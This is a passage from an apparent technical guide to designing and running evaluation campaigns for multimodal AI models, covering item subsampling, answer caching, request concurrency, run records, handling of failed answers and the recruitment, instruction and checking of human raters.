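New items are rarely free. The *Video-MME-v2* team spent roughly an hour of human work on each question. Let R be the cost of making an item divided by the cost of getting and scoring one answer to it from every model. For a fixed budget, the most precise design has about

K = √(R × I/D)

repeats, where D and I are now the two parts of the paired variance. In this example both are 0.10, so three repeats are best when an item costs nine times as much as a round of answers. If a round from 20 configurations cost $1, that would mean items at $9 each. At $30 per item, five or six repeats would be better. Repeats are also worth buying when the team wants to report how stable each model is, whatever they do for the standard error.

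Some evaluators lower the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, to try to avoid the problem. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that low temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on half the items and always wrong on the rest. The variance from items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the total variance. Wang found a similar effect on a test of reasoning about code: a lower temperature moved the noise from attempts to items and left the total about the same. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

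When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring it by the probability it assigns to the correct letter, which eliminates the randomness of sampling an answer. Evaluators can't do this when the model reasons before answering or when the service doesn't provide the probabilities.

### Running only some of the items

A team can also save money by running only part of a large benchmark. If it picks the items at random, the formulas above still apply with a smaller n. Many researchers have tried to improve on random selection by choosing items that should reproduce the full result.

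In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early multimodal example, LMMs-Eval Lite, from 15 datasets. They shortened only datasets with more than 1,500 items, using software to convert each item's image and text into a list of numbers representing its content, then picking items so that everything left out was close to something they kept. As a check, they compared the short and full scores of six versions of one model, LLaVA. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 for four datasets, but the correlation for another, MME, was so low that they kept all of it.

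Six versions of one model are a weak test, because a correlation of 0.87 across six points has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. Zhang, Li and colleagues present the set as a source of quick feedback during training and say it is not designed to compare model families fully.

It is harder to choose a subset that also works for models released later. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used 19 benchmarks to test 11 methods that predict a new model's full score from a few items and earlier models' results. The methods were markedly less accurate for models stronger than the ones they had learned from, and few of them then beat a simple average over a random sample. This is a serious weakness in a campaign, because the purpose is usually to test the newest models.

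Random sampling also did well in later tests that included multimodal benchmarks. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found that across 16 multimodal benchmarks, scores on a random tenth of the items differed from the full score by 2.9 points on average, and scores on a random fifth by 2.0. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets from a larger pool and keeps the one on which five trial models score closest to their averages for the pool. It reduced the two errors to 2.6 and 1.7 points. In a separate test that used older models to choose items and newer ones to check them, BestRand still did slightly better than a plain random sample, while the methods fitted to past results did worse.

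These errors make subsets look somewhat worse for comparing models than they are. Ling and colleagues attribute much of the risk of a large error to subsets that happen to be easier or harder for all the models. An easy subset raises every model's score, which matters if the team reports the score itself, but the increase largely cancels out in a paired comparison.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) reports the most extensive image results on rankings. It cut 43 benchmarks with 386,324 items to 9,377 items in five of 18 ability categories. The short version ranked 30 models almost as the full set did, with a rank correlation of 0.959, where 1 means an identical order. But the item selection had used results from those same 30 models. When the selection used 15 models and the test used the other 15, the correlation averaged 0.892. In a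 ranking of 15, that corresponds to a typical model being about two places away from its position in the full-set ranking.

Most of that loss came from dropping whole categories. With all 18 categories and about 5% of the items, the correlation on unseen models was 0.956. Since two large categories supply most of the items in the short version, keeping all 18 would have taken only 11,498 items, about 2,100 more than the short version uses. An evaluation that has to use fewer items should therefore reduce the number in every category before dropping any category entirely.

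Ok and colleagues also chose items using the 15 oldest models and tested them on the 15 newest. The rank correlation within categories averaged 0.936, slightly higher than in their random splits, so they found no sign that the chosen items ranked newer models less accurately. The test was somewhat generous, because results from all 30 models had already influenced which items were available for selection. Some categories had much lower correlations than the average. In the random splits, the correlation for spatial reasoning, with 113 items, was 0.801.

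A high rank correlation between a subset and the full benchmark does not prove that careful item selection was worth the effort. On text benchmarks, *DualEval* (2026) recovered the full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.95 from the 10% of items that best separated the models, though it recommends reselecting items as models improve. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested two selection rules and found that neither reliably beat random selection at any subset size, partly because random subsets already came close to the full ranking.

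Rank correlation can also be high even when a subset puts close competitors in the wrong order, because models far apart in accuracy are easy to rank. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured the smallest accuracy gap at which a subset ranked models consistently with the full benchmark. With ten MMLU questions, the tinyBenchmarks method beat random sampling but still needed models to be 12.5 points apart. With 500 questions, both methods needed a gap of 2 points. The full benchmark has its own sampling error, which these gaps don't account for.

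For the invented campaign, a random sample within each family works better for pilots and less important configurations. In the video family, the team should take a few questions from every video. Two questions from each of the 200 videos give 400 questions and an interval of ±5.1 points at 70% correct, compared with ±3.9 for all 2,000 questions. Taking all ten questions from only 40 videos would also give 400 questions, but the interval would be ±8.6 points.

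## Running the models and keeping the records

Once the team has chosen its items and the number of repeats, it has to collect 720,000 answers without losing, duplicating or mislabelling any of them. Services will reject some requests, programs will crash partway through, and some replies will be unreadable. The team needs software that can recover from these problems and records that show where they occurred.

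### From question to score

Suppose a configuration is answering one instance from the video family, the question "Why did she leave the room?", for the second of three times. The software loads the video and the prompt, sends them to the model, saves the answer and scores it later. LMMs-Eval works this way, and its developers describe its design and bugs in detail.

Loading a video means decoding the file and picking out still frames. Version 0.7 of LMMs-Eval has one function that does this for all models, taking either a set number of evenly spaced frames or a set number per second. This makes comparisons fairer, because two models that are each meant to get 64 frames from a video get the same ones. In the invented campaign, each video is used in 600 instances (ten questions, 20 configurations and three repeats), so the team should decode it once for each frame setting and keep the frames.

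LMMs-Eval writes each answer to disk as soon as it arrives and scores it later. Collecting answers is much more expensive than scoring them, and the team may never get the same answers again if the provider changes the model. If the judge's instructions contain a mistake, the team can correct them and rescore the saved answers without querying the tested models again.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they should be scored only on the answer. Otherwise, a scoring rule that extracts the first number in a reply might take the 4 in "I can see at least 4 on the left" as the final count. Version 0.7 of the toolkit removes the reasoning before scoring and saves the original text. Before that, only six of the toolkit's model files dealt with the problem, although it supported more than 30 models.

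*FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two programs that communicate over a network. An evaluation server holds the items and scores the answers, while a model runner queries the model. The runner requests a list of tasks, the details of one task and then its items one at a time, and submits the answers. He and colleagues separated the programs because the tested model and the scorer, which may include a judge model, can need conflicting software and compete for the same hardware. They have used FlagEvalMM to evaluate more than 50 understanding models and 30 generation models. The runner needs only the prompts and media, so a neutral host could use the same design to keep its answer keys on its own server.

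### Reusing saved answers

A long run will probably stop and restart several times, and a cache keeps the team from paying twice for the same answer. The software stores each answer under a key, a short fingerprint it computes from the details of the request, and reuses the answer when the same request comes up again.

The notes for version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval describe a cache key built from the input, the settings and the code version. If any of these changes, so does the key, and the software queries the model again. The project's caching guide, *Response Cache*, describes a somewhat different key, which combines the task's name, the item's number, the generation settings and a fingerprint of the task's configuration. The software stores each model's answers separately. The guide lists neither the code version nor a fingerprint of the image or video as part of the key. If the team replaced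 a corrupted photo but kept the item number, the software could therefore return the answer to the old photo. FlagEvalMM avoids this by including the images in the key.

Repeats need special care when answers are cached. An older LMMs-Eval cache identified answers only by task and item, so when evaluators asked for several random answers to one question, it returned the first answer every time. EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases* page calls this a data corruption bug, which version 0.6.1 fixed. In the invented campaign, the bug would have made 480,000 of the 720,000 instances copies, and every model would have appeared to give the same answer each time a question was repeated.

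LMMs-Eval now reuses a cached answer only if the settings make the model's output deterministic. This is safe, but a team that samples answers at random can't use the cache to resume after a crash, even though the toolkit's log still contains those answers. Inspect's *Caching* guide describes a better solution for a campaign with repeats. Inspect includes the repeat number in the cache key, so each repeat's answer is stored separately.

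All of these keys stay the same when a provider changes the model but keeps its name. Inspect's guide gives the example of "gpt-5.5", a name that can point to different versions over time, and recommends a dated name such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Inspect also discards cached answers after a week by default. In FlagEvalMM's source code, the cache stores each answer with a key but no date, so users can't tell from the cache how old an answer is.

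Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because the provider may change the software or hardware that runs the model. The team should therefore start the final run with an empty cache, finish each configuration within a few days and record the time of every request. It can also ask the same 200 questions at the start and end of the run, with the cache off. If marks normally change on 10% of items between attempts, about 20 marks should change, usually between 12 and 28. Forty changes would be strong evidence that the service had changed.

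### Sending requests in parallel

If requests are sent one at a time, most of the time is spent waiting, but sending too many at once makes the service slow down or reject them. Adaptive concurrency adjusts the number of simultaneous requests during the run. LMMs-Eval's controller monitors the share of requests that fail, the share that the service rejects for exceeding its rate limit, and the time within which 95% of requests finish.

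In the project's sample settings, the controller starts with 16 simultaneous requests and can vary the number between 1 and 64. If more than 5% of requests fail, it multiplies the number by 0.75, for example from 16 to 12. It also reduces the number when the 95th-percentile response time exceeds 15 seconds. When the service is handling the load well, the controller gradually increases the number. The software sends a new request as soon as an old one finishes, so one slow video does not delay the other items.

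The developers tested this on 100 items from the image benchmark MME. They used ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and kept the prompts and settings the same throughout:

| Method | Simultaneous requests | Requests per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 0.33 | 305 seconds |
| Fixed number | 24 | 1.93 | 52 seconds |
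| Adaptive | 16 | 2.46 | 41 seconds |

The adaptive method was 7.5 times as fast as sending one request at a time, but most of that gain came from working in parallel, since a fixed 24 parallel requests was 5.9 times as fast. The adaptive method was 28% faster than the fixed 24, but the evidence for this is weak because the test was small, network conditions varied and the published comparison has no run with a fixed 16 requests.

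One configuration in the invented campaign would take about four hours to produce its 36,000 answers at 2.46 requests per second, and about 30 hours at 0.33. The real run would take longer because questions that involve video or long reasoning take longer to answer than MME's. Models from different providers can run at the same time, but models from the same provider may share a rate limit.

Sending all the questions about a video close together, with the frames before the question, can reduce the cost because some services charge less for input they have recently processed. According to Inspect's guide, Anthropic charges about 25% extra to store input and 90% less to reuse it. For ten questions about the same frames, the frames would then cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of sending them once, instead of ten times. This works only if the later requests arrive after the service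 has stored the frames and before it discards them.

### What each record contains

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code commit and all relevant settings. A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. Here is a sample record for the video question, with invented values:

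| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Run purpose and evaluation version | Final run, version 1.2.0 |
| Code commit | 4e7a91c |
| Family, video and item | Events in a video, video-0147, question 6 |
| Repeat | 2 of 3 |
| Model requested | example-model-2026-09-15 |
| Model named in the reply | example-model-2026-09-15 |
| Provider | The developer's own service |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning, up to 8,192 output tokens |
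| Prompt | "Why did she leave the room? Answer in one sentence." |
| Media fingerprint | 8c02f5d1 |
| Frame sampling | 64 evenly spaced frames, no soundtrack |
| Image resolution | 1,920 × 1,080 in the file, 960 × 540 as sent |
| Time sent and time taken | 12 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC, 19 seconds |
| Attempts | 2 (rate limit on the first) |
| Outcome | Answered, model stopped by itself |
| Raw answer | "She heard the phone ringing in the hall and went to get it." |
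| Answer sent for scoring | Same as the raw answer |
| Answer key | To answer the phone |
| Judge and instructions | example-judge-2026-08-01, instructions version 3 |
| Judge output | "Gives the same reason as the key. Correct." |
| Score | 1 |

Recording each run's purpose keeps debugging runs out of the final average. Recording the number of attempts lets the team check whether items that needed a retry have different scores from the rest. The team also needs the video's identifier to compute clustered standard errors, and the judge's exact version because providers retire old models.

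Items need permanent identifiers. Inspect's *Log Files* guide explains that Inspect numbers items automatically if the dataset has no identifiers, but these numbers are unreliable if someone shuffles the dataset. Inspect could then match a saved answer to the wrong question after a restart.

The record should also contain the settings the software used, which may differ from what someone typed. Older versions of LMMs-Eval silently ignored misspelled settings in a configuration file, such as "modle" for "model". Version 0.7 stops with an error when it finds one. It also combines the defaults, the configuration file and any last-minute changes, and saves the complete settings with the results.

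At 2 kB each, all 720,000 text records would take up about 1.4 GB. Media are much larger, and Inspect puts full copies of images in its logs by default. If each frame took up 50 kB, storing 64 frames with each of the 120,000 video-understanding instances would require 384 GB. It is better to store the input media once and put a fingerprint in each record. The team has to keep all the images and videos that the models generate, because they are the answers. At 10 MB each, the 120,000 generated videos would take up 1.2 TB.

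### From a small trial to the full run

The Network recommends starting with small runs, then alternating between debugging runs and larger validation runs until everything works. For the invented campaign, running 20 items per family on every configuration would make 2,400 instances. If a fault affected 10% of the items in a family, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one affected item. If it affected 1%, the chance would be only 18%, so the team should also include the largest image, the longest video and any unusual file types.

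The trial should use the same parallelism as the full run. For example, LMMs-Eval 0.6.1 fixed a bug in its Qwen3-VL code that occurred only when the code processed more than one item at a time. A trial that processed items one by one would have missed it.

The next step is to reproduce a published score, preferably by running an established benchmark with the developer's settings. The Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's, but two to five items are far too few for that. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, publishes reference scores for this purpose. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists 91.0 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, at a temperature of 1.0 and with up to 16,384 output tokens. On 1,000 items, a score of 91% has an interval of about ±1.8 points, so a result of 85% from another provider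 would need an explanation.

The acceptable size of a discrepancy is partly a matter of judgement. LMMs-Eval's developers compared eight of their scores for two language models with published ones. The four scores for Qwen-2.5-7B were within 0.9 points of the published ones, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.35 on the science benchmark SciBench, compared with a published 10.78. The developers accept any difference of up to 5 points. That is too lenient for a campaign meant to detect differences of 2 points, and here the new score is over 40% higher than the published one. A different prompt or scoring rule might explain the gap, but the team should find the cause before the full run.

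Two runs can get the same total score with different answers. When the LMMs-Eval developers ran eight long-video questions twice with the same code, the score was 50% both times, but only six of the eight answers matched. They attribute the differences to randomness at the provider.

People should read transcripts during the full run, while there is still time to correct a fault, as well as afterwards. Ten random transcripts from each family for each configuration would make 1,200, or about 20 hours of reading at one minute each. If none of a configuration's 60 transcripts showed a certain fault, the fault would probably affect less than 5% of its answers. The team should also read a sample of failed and unusually short or long answers, since random sampling will include few of them.

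Software can search the remaining transcripts for refusals, formatting mistakes and signs of cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online. The Network advises checking the results of AI scanners against human labels. Keyword searches need checking too. NVIDIA's evaluation software identifies refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", so it could mistake a valid answer such as "I cannot see a seventh heron, so there are six" for a refusal.

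### How faults show up

It is hard to tell from individual answers that a provider is serving a model poorly. If the provider compresses the model's weights to save memory, or limits how much input it can handle, the replies will still be fluent but somewhat worse on average. The clearest sign is a score well below the developer's on the same benchmark. Another check is to send settings that the service should reject. The official versions of some Kimi models allow only fixed values for temperature and several other settings, and the test in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* guide checks that a provider refuses other values. A provider that accepts them may be running the model incorrectly.

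A wrong chat template usually has more visible effects. The template is the hidden markup that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. If it is wrong, the model may continue the user's question, write both sides of a conversation, leave stray markup in its answer or keep going until it reaches the output limit. The team should count unreadable answers and answers that hit the limit for each configuration. A sudden jump in either count for one model is a reason to look at its raw requests. Inspect saves the first few requests and replies for each model in full, as well as any that fail.

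Counting the records reveals a silent crash. Each configuration in the invented campaign should have exactly 36,000 records, one for every combination of item and repeat. Too few means something stopped early, and too many means some answers appear twice. Inspect also gives each log a status, and a log still marked "started" after the program has ended comes from a crashed run.

MedVision, a benchmark that tests how well models locate and measure things in medical scans, has had several of these faults. Its *Release v1.1.1* notes describe the corrections. In one case, LMMs-Eval, which MedVision uses to run models, did not report an error to the scripts that had started it, so the scripts marked crashed tasks as done. In another, MedVision included extra analysis files when it collected the results, so it could count the same answers twice.

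A more serious bug cut off the models' answers. The software used a blank line to separate examples in a prompt, and mistakenly told the models to stop writing at a blank line too. Models that reasoned in paragraphs stopped after the first one and never reached an answer. For InternVL3-38B and Llama-3.2-Vision, the developers observed runs with no readable answers. Reading the transcripts would have revealed the problem within minutes, but someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that these models couldn't do the task.

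Another MedVision bug would have been much harder to find this way, because the answers looked normal. Some models add blank borders to an image before processing it, and their prompts gave the wrong image size or scale. A model could then locate the edges of a tumour correctly and still calculate the wrong length. The developers advise rerunning the affected models on non-square images. To find such a fault, the team has to compare the image size in the prompt with the size the model processes, which is one reason to record image resolution.

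### Missing and unreadable answers

Suppose a configuration gets 690 of 1,000 items right and 230 wrong, and the other 80 attempts fail. Its score is 690/1,000 = 69.0% of all items, or 690/920 = 75.0% of the items it answered. This 6-point gap is three times the difference the campaign aims to detect.

The lower figure counts every failure as a wrong answer. The higher figure is a fair estimate for all 1,000 items only if the model would have done equally well on the missing 80, which is unlikely if most of them were very long videos. Without any assumption about the missing answers, the complete score could be anywhere from 69.0% to 77.0%.

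Programs within one project can score unreadable answers differently. Before version 1.1.1, part of MedVision's code recorded the score for an unreadable detection answer as "not a number", a value that averaging software often skips, while the main summary program counted the same answer as zero. The developers have since adopted zero throughout.

The right treatment depends on what went wrong. If the 80 failures were 30 refusals, 20 format errors and 30 infrastructure failures, the team could apply these rules:

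| Failure | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 | Count as wrong and report the refusal rate |
| Format error | 20 | Count as wrong, unless the team's own software caused it |
| Infrastructure failure | 30 | Try again, then exclude any that still fail and report how many |

If none of the 30 infrastructure failures could be recovered, the score would be 690/970 = 71.1%. If all 30 succeeded on a retry and 21 of the answers were right, the score would be 711/1,000, also 71.1%.

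A refusal to answer an ordinary question counts as wrong because it leaves the user without an answer. Inspect's *Handling Errors* guide describes a similar default, in which a refusal is not an error and Inspect scores whatever the model produced. Items that a model should refuse need their own scoring rule in the protocol.

A format error is an answer that the scoring software cannot read, such as a paragraph with no final choice. Inspect's pattern-matching scorers give it a zero and label it an invalid response format, while an empty reply gets a zero and the label "no response". These labels let the team count each kind of failure. An answer cut off by the registered output limit also counts as wrong, because the limit is part of the configuration. But if the team's own software cut the answer short, as in MedVision, this is an infrastructure fault, and the team should rerun the item.

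Teams should retry only after infrastructure failures, such as lost connections, rate limits and service outages, and should give every configuration the same maximum number of retries. If a team also retried unreadable answers, a model that gave a readable answer only half the time would appear to do so 94% of the time with up to three retries. LMMs-Eval's cache can cause a mild version of this problem because it does not store empty answers. After a restart, the model gets another chance at the items it left blank, but not at those it got wrong.

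Even legitimate retries can bias the results if the errors occur mainly on certain kinds of item. Inspect's guide therefore recommends checking whether retried items have noticeably different scores from the others. When two models are compared, an item still missing for one should be left out for both.

Inspect normally stops a run at the first error, but evaluators can set an error tolerance, and its guide gives 10% as an example. A 10% tolerance may be convenient during development, but it is too high for a final score, because with 10% of the answers missing, the score could lie anywhere in a 10-point range. To detect differences of 2 points, the invented campaign should aim for no more than 0.5% missing answers, or 30 of the 6,000 instances for each configuration in a family.

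Sometimes the judge returns an unreadable verdict on a readable answer. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* treats this as a failure of the grader and leaves the answer unscored, without automatically retrying the judge. The team should send the saved answer to the judge again, without asking the tested model for a new one, and have a person score any answers that still have no verdict.

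## Collecting human ratings

Software can score counting tasks by comparing numbers, but a generated video has no reference answer, so a person has to judge whether it shows what the prompt asked for. An evaluation campaign also needs human ratings to measure how often its automatic rater is wrong.

Failing to check automatic measures against human ratings has misled researchers before. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared human ratings of four image models with their FID scores. FID, then the most popular automatic measure, compares the statistics of generated and real images. FID ranked CogView2 first, but people ranked it third for realism.

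### Raters and test takers

Raters mark the models' answers. Test takers answer the questions themselves, which gives a human baseline to compare with the models' scores. The same person should not do both jobs on the same items, because raters have usually seen the answer key.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 people and 25 models on 522 questions about what images and videos imply. Both the people and the models gave free-form answers. In an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), several people stand around a light aircraft in a hangar, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew. The aircraft's access panels are open, which shows that they are crew. The people scored 93.1%, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

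The human score is high partly by design. Of the 3,466 questions drafted, the benchmark includes only those that passed three rounds of review with unanimous approval. Reviewers dropped questions whose answers people might dispute, so 93.1% doesn't measure how well people answer visual questions in general. The filter probably doesn't explain the 40-point gap, since clear questions should help models too. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar design, in which people with no prior training must be able to solve all 135 environments.

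The number of people who answered each question also matters. Guo and colleagues' participants were sure of 459 answers, of which 94.1% were correct, and unsure of 63, of which 85.7% were correct. About 486 of the 522 answers were therefore correct, and the total suggests that each question was answered by one person. The baseline therefore describes the combined accuracy of a group that divided the test among its members, with an interval of about ±2.2 points, and shows little about how much individuals differ.

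In the invented campaign, a human baseline on 200 items from each of the four understanding families would take about 13 hours at one minute per answer. The test takers should get the same images, frames and soundtrack as the models, and their answers should be scored by the same rules.

### Choosing a rating format

Raters can judge generated media in several ways, and the choice can change which model comes out ahead. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four formats for judging whether an image matches its prompt:

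- On a five-point scale, the rater grades how consistent the image is with the prompt.
- In word-by-word marking, the rater marks each word of the prompt as matching the image, not matching it or unsure.
- With yes-or-no questions, the rater answers questions that software has written from the prompt, such as "Is there a church?"
- In a side-by-side choice, the rater sees two models' images and picks the better match.

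The study used 2,000 prompts and four image models: Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Half the prompts came from existing datasets, and the other half targeted particular skills, such as counting or writing text in an image. Three raters judged each item, which gives 72,000 answers for the three single-image formats and 36,000 for the side-by-side format. The 40 raters gave about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours, or roughly one every minute and a half.

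On the prompts from existing datasets, the average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, put the models in different orders:

| Format | Imagen | Muse | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Word by word | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second when raters used a five-point scale or marked individual words, but last when they answered yes-or-no questions. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because Imagen scored significantly below Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the first two methods and significantly above it when raters answered questions or compared images side by side.

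On the skill prompts, Muse had the highest average and Stable Diffusion 1.5 the lowest in all three single-image formats. Wiles and colleagues found that formats can give conflicting results when a prompt is hard to judge. The way "unsure" ratings were handled may also have contributed to such conflicts. On the prompts from existing datasets, 44% of the word-by-word ratings for Imagen were "unsure", compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

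Raters agreed most when they marked words or answered questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.57 and 0.82 for these formats, compared with 0.36 to 0.78 for the five-point scale and 0.39 to 0.60 for side-by-side choices. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a word-by-word score combines many small decisions, while raters can have little basis for choosing between two similar images.

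The detailed formats also have problems. For the prompt "A church without a steeple", the software generated a question about whether the church had a steeple, so a "no" could count against a correct image. For "A wood carving of an owl", it generated questions about an owl and a carving, but none about whether the owl was the carving. Word-by-word marking took about 30 seconds longer per image than the five-point scale, and raters who saw the same fault sometimes marked different words.

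Later projects still used different formats. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, chose side-by-side comparison because they considered it easier for raters than grading. Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *GeneVA*, had people draw boxes around faults in generated videos, describe the faults and grade each video from 1 to 7. Videos with more of their area inside boxes tended to get lower grades, but the correlation was only −0.26, so marking faults is a poor substitute for grading overall quality. Neither project tested its format against another on the same videos.

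In the invented campaign, yes-or-no questions are the best main format for rating generated images and videos, because the answers show why an output failed. A person should write or check every question. The team should also have raters choose the better of two outputs, shown side by side, on a smaller sample. If the two formats produce different rankings, the report should give both results.

### Recruiting and paying raters

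The choice of raters can affect scores as much as the choice of format. Otani and colleagues gave the same 200 images to groups of adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half the images were real photographs and half were generated by Stable Diffusion.

| Requirement for raters | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match to text | Median time per task | Realism of generated images, 1 to 5 |
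|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 past tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 seconds | 3.81 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 seconds | 2.83 |
| The same, and passed a three-question test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 seconds | 2.71 |
| The marketplace's "Master" status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 seconds | 2.65 |

The raters who met only the experience requirement worked fastest and agreed with each other least. They also gave the generated images much higher marks. The gap in realism ratings between real and generated images was 0.97 points in this group and 1.93 among the Masters. Careless rating can therefore shrink a true difference as well as add noise, and a good approval record is not enough to prevent it. But stricter requirements leave fewer eligible people, and raters can fake their location.

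Attentive people with good eyesight and fluent English can provide most of the campaign's ratings, but some ratings require special knowledge. A rater who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink mentioned in one of Gecko's prompts, can't tell whether a model has drawn one correctly.

Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per task in their main study, or about $10 an hour at the median time of 18 seconds. Kang and colleagues also paid $10 an hour. If the team pays per rating, it should time a pilot before setting the price, because $0.08 per rating comes to $9.60 an hour at 30 seconds each but only $2.40 at two minutes. Paying by the hour instead removes the incentive to rush.

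Limiting how many tasks each person can rate keeps a few raters from dominating the results. Otani's and Zhang's teams both set the limit at 250 tasks per marketplace worker. Raters should also know before agreeing to take part that generated media can be disturbing.

### Instructions and trial rounds

Vague questions produce inconsistent ratings even from careful people. Otani and colleagues tested two versions of a five-point scale on 200 images. One asked about general quality and used standard labels, while the other used more specific wording and asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated. The specific version raised agreement between raters (alpha) from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for how well the image matched the text.

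*TerraVis* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether generated images are physically plausible, so it penalises hands with six fingers and cups that float. Raters first answered whether an image had any violation, then graded it on a scale that defines every grade. For example, a 5 means no visible violation, a 4 means one minor violation, and a 2 means one major violation, with or without a minor one. Three people rated each of 4,500 images, at about $0.08 per rating. Agreement (alpha) was 0.686 for images from one set of prompts and 0.513 for the other. Fu and colleagues added the yes-or-no question to improve agreement, but they had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much it helped.

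Written definitions work better with examples. Zhang and colleagues gave raters two or three points to consider for each quality, and illustrated each point with an example and an explanation. Among raters recruited by a laboratory, alpha for video quality was 0.224 without this training and 0.339 with it, and alpha for motion quality was 0.164 without it and 0.321 with it. The trained raters, unlike the untrained ones, also ranked the five video models in the same order as experienced marketplace workers. Alpha was still low after training, and each laboratory group had only five people, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

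Before the full round, raters should mark a small trial set independently. He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoScore*, had 20 raters grade videos on five aspects as 1, 2 or 3. After a training session with examples, the raters did trial rounds of 30 and 100 videos. He and colleagues considered agreement good enough to go ahead, citing values of kappa and alpha of around 0.4 or 0.5. Their detailed results for the second trial are less reassuring:

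| Aspect | Matching grades | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 78.7% | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Consistency over time | 69.9% | 0.562 | 0.579 |
| Amount of movement | 91.3% | 0.565 | 0.620 |
| Match to the text | 57.0% | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| Factual consistency | 72.7% | −0.089 | −0.106 |

Raters' grades for factual consistency matched 72.7% of the time, slightly less than chance would predict. If nearly every video got the same grade, the trial couldn't test whether raters would recognise the exceptions. A better trial would include several clear examples of each grade. Another round on visual quality, match to the text and factual consistency would have been worth the delay, since the raters went on to grade 33,600 videos over four weeks.

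In the invented campaign, a trial of 60 outputs per generation family, with ten raters per output, would produce 1,200 ratings and take 40 hours of rater time at two minutes per rating. After the trial, the raters should discuss their disagreements, and the team should revise any unclear instructions and run a new trial. The team should exclude the trial outputs from the final results.

### Blinding, order and hidden checks

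Raters should not know which model produced an output, because a famous name can influence their marks. Removing the name from the screen may not be enough, since watermarks and frame rates can also give the model away. He et al. cropped the watermark from videos made by Pika, a commercial generator, and converted every video to eight frames per second. The cropping was necessary, but the conversion may have hidden real differences in smoothness. If the evaluation measures smoothness, raters should see the original frame rate even if it hints at which model made the video.

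The software should shuffle the outputs separately for each rater, so that no model's videos always come last, when raters are tired. In side-by-side choices, each model should appear on the left about half the time, because some people favour one side when they are unsure. Kang and colleagues also made raters watch each video to the end before rating it.

Hidden check items, which are outputs with an obvious correct rating, help the team find raters who have stopped paying attention. One example is a picture of a blue car for the prompt "a red motorcycle". Suppose 10 of a rater's 200 yes-or-no ratings are checks, and the team reviews the work of anyone who misses three or more. Someone clicking at random would miss at least three about 95% of the time, while a careful rater who gets each check right 95% of the time would do so about 1% of the time.

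The checks must have obvious answers. If they include matters of taste, the team will remove raters who hold a minority view. Checks also miss raters who pay attention but score too generously. He and colleagues found several such raters through random inspections during the main round, then reviewed the affected ratings with them.

### Settling disagreements

Having two people rate every output, and a third only where needed, can save a lot of work. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) studied whether video models register that they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. For comparison, human raters judged 900 screens, each showing a question, its answer options and the exact frames a model had received. Raters said whether the frames were enough to answer the question (yes, no or uncertain) and then answered it. They did not see the correct answer, the timestamps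 or the model's output.

Two people judged all 900 screens. They disagreed on at least one of the two questions for 317 screens, and a third person judged only those screens. The judging took 12.6 hours, or about 21 seconds per judgment. Having the third person judge the other 583 screens as well would have added about 3.5 hours.

Ben-Ami and colleagues warn against treating the result of this tie-breaking procedure as a majority vote of three raters. If the only options were yes and no, the two methods would normally give the same labels, because two raters who agree already outvote a third. With three options, one rater can say yes, another no and the tie-breaker "uncertain", so only one of the three raters chose the final label.

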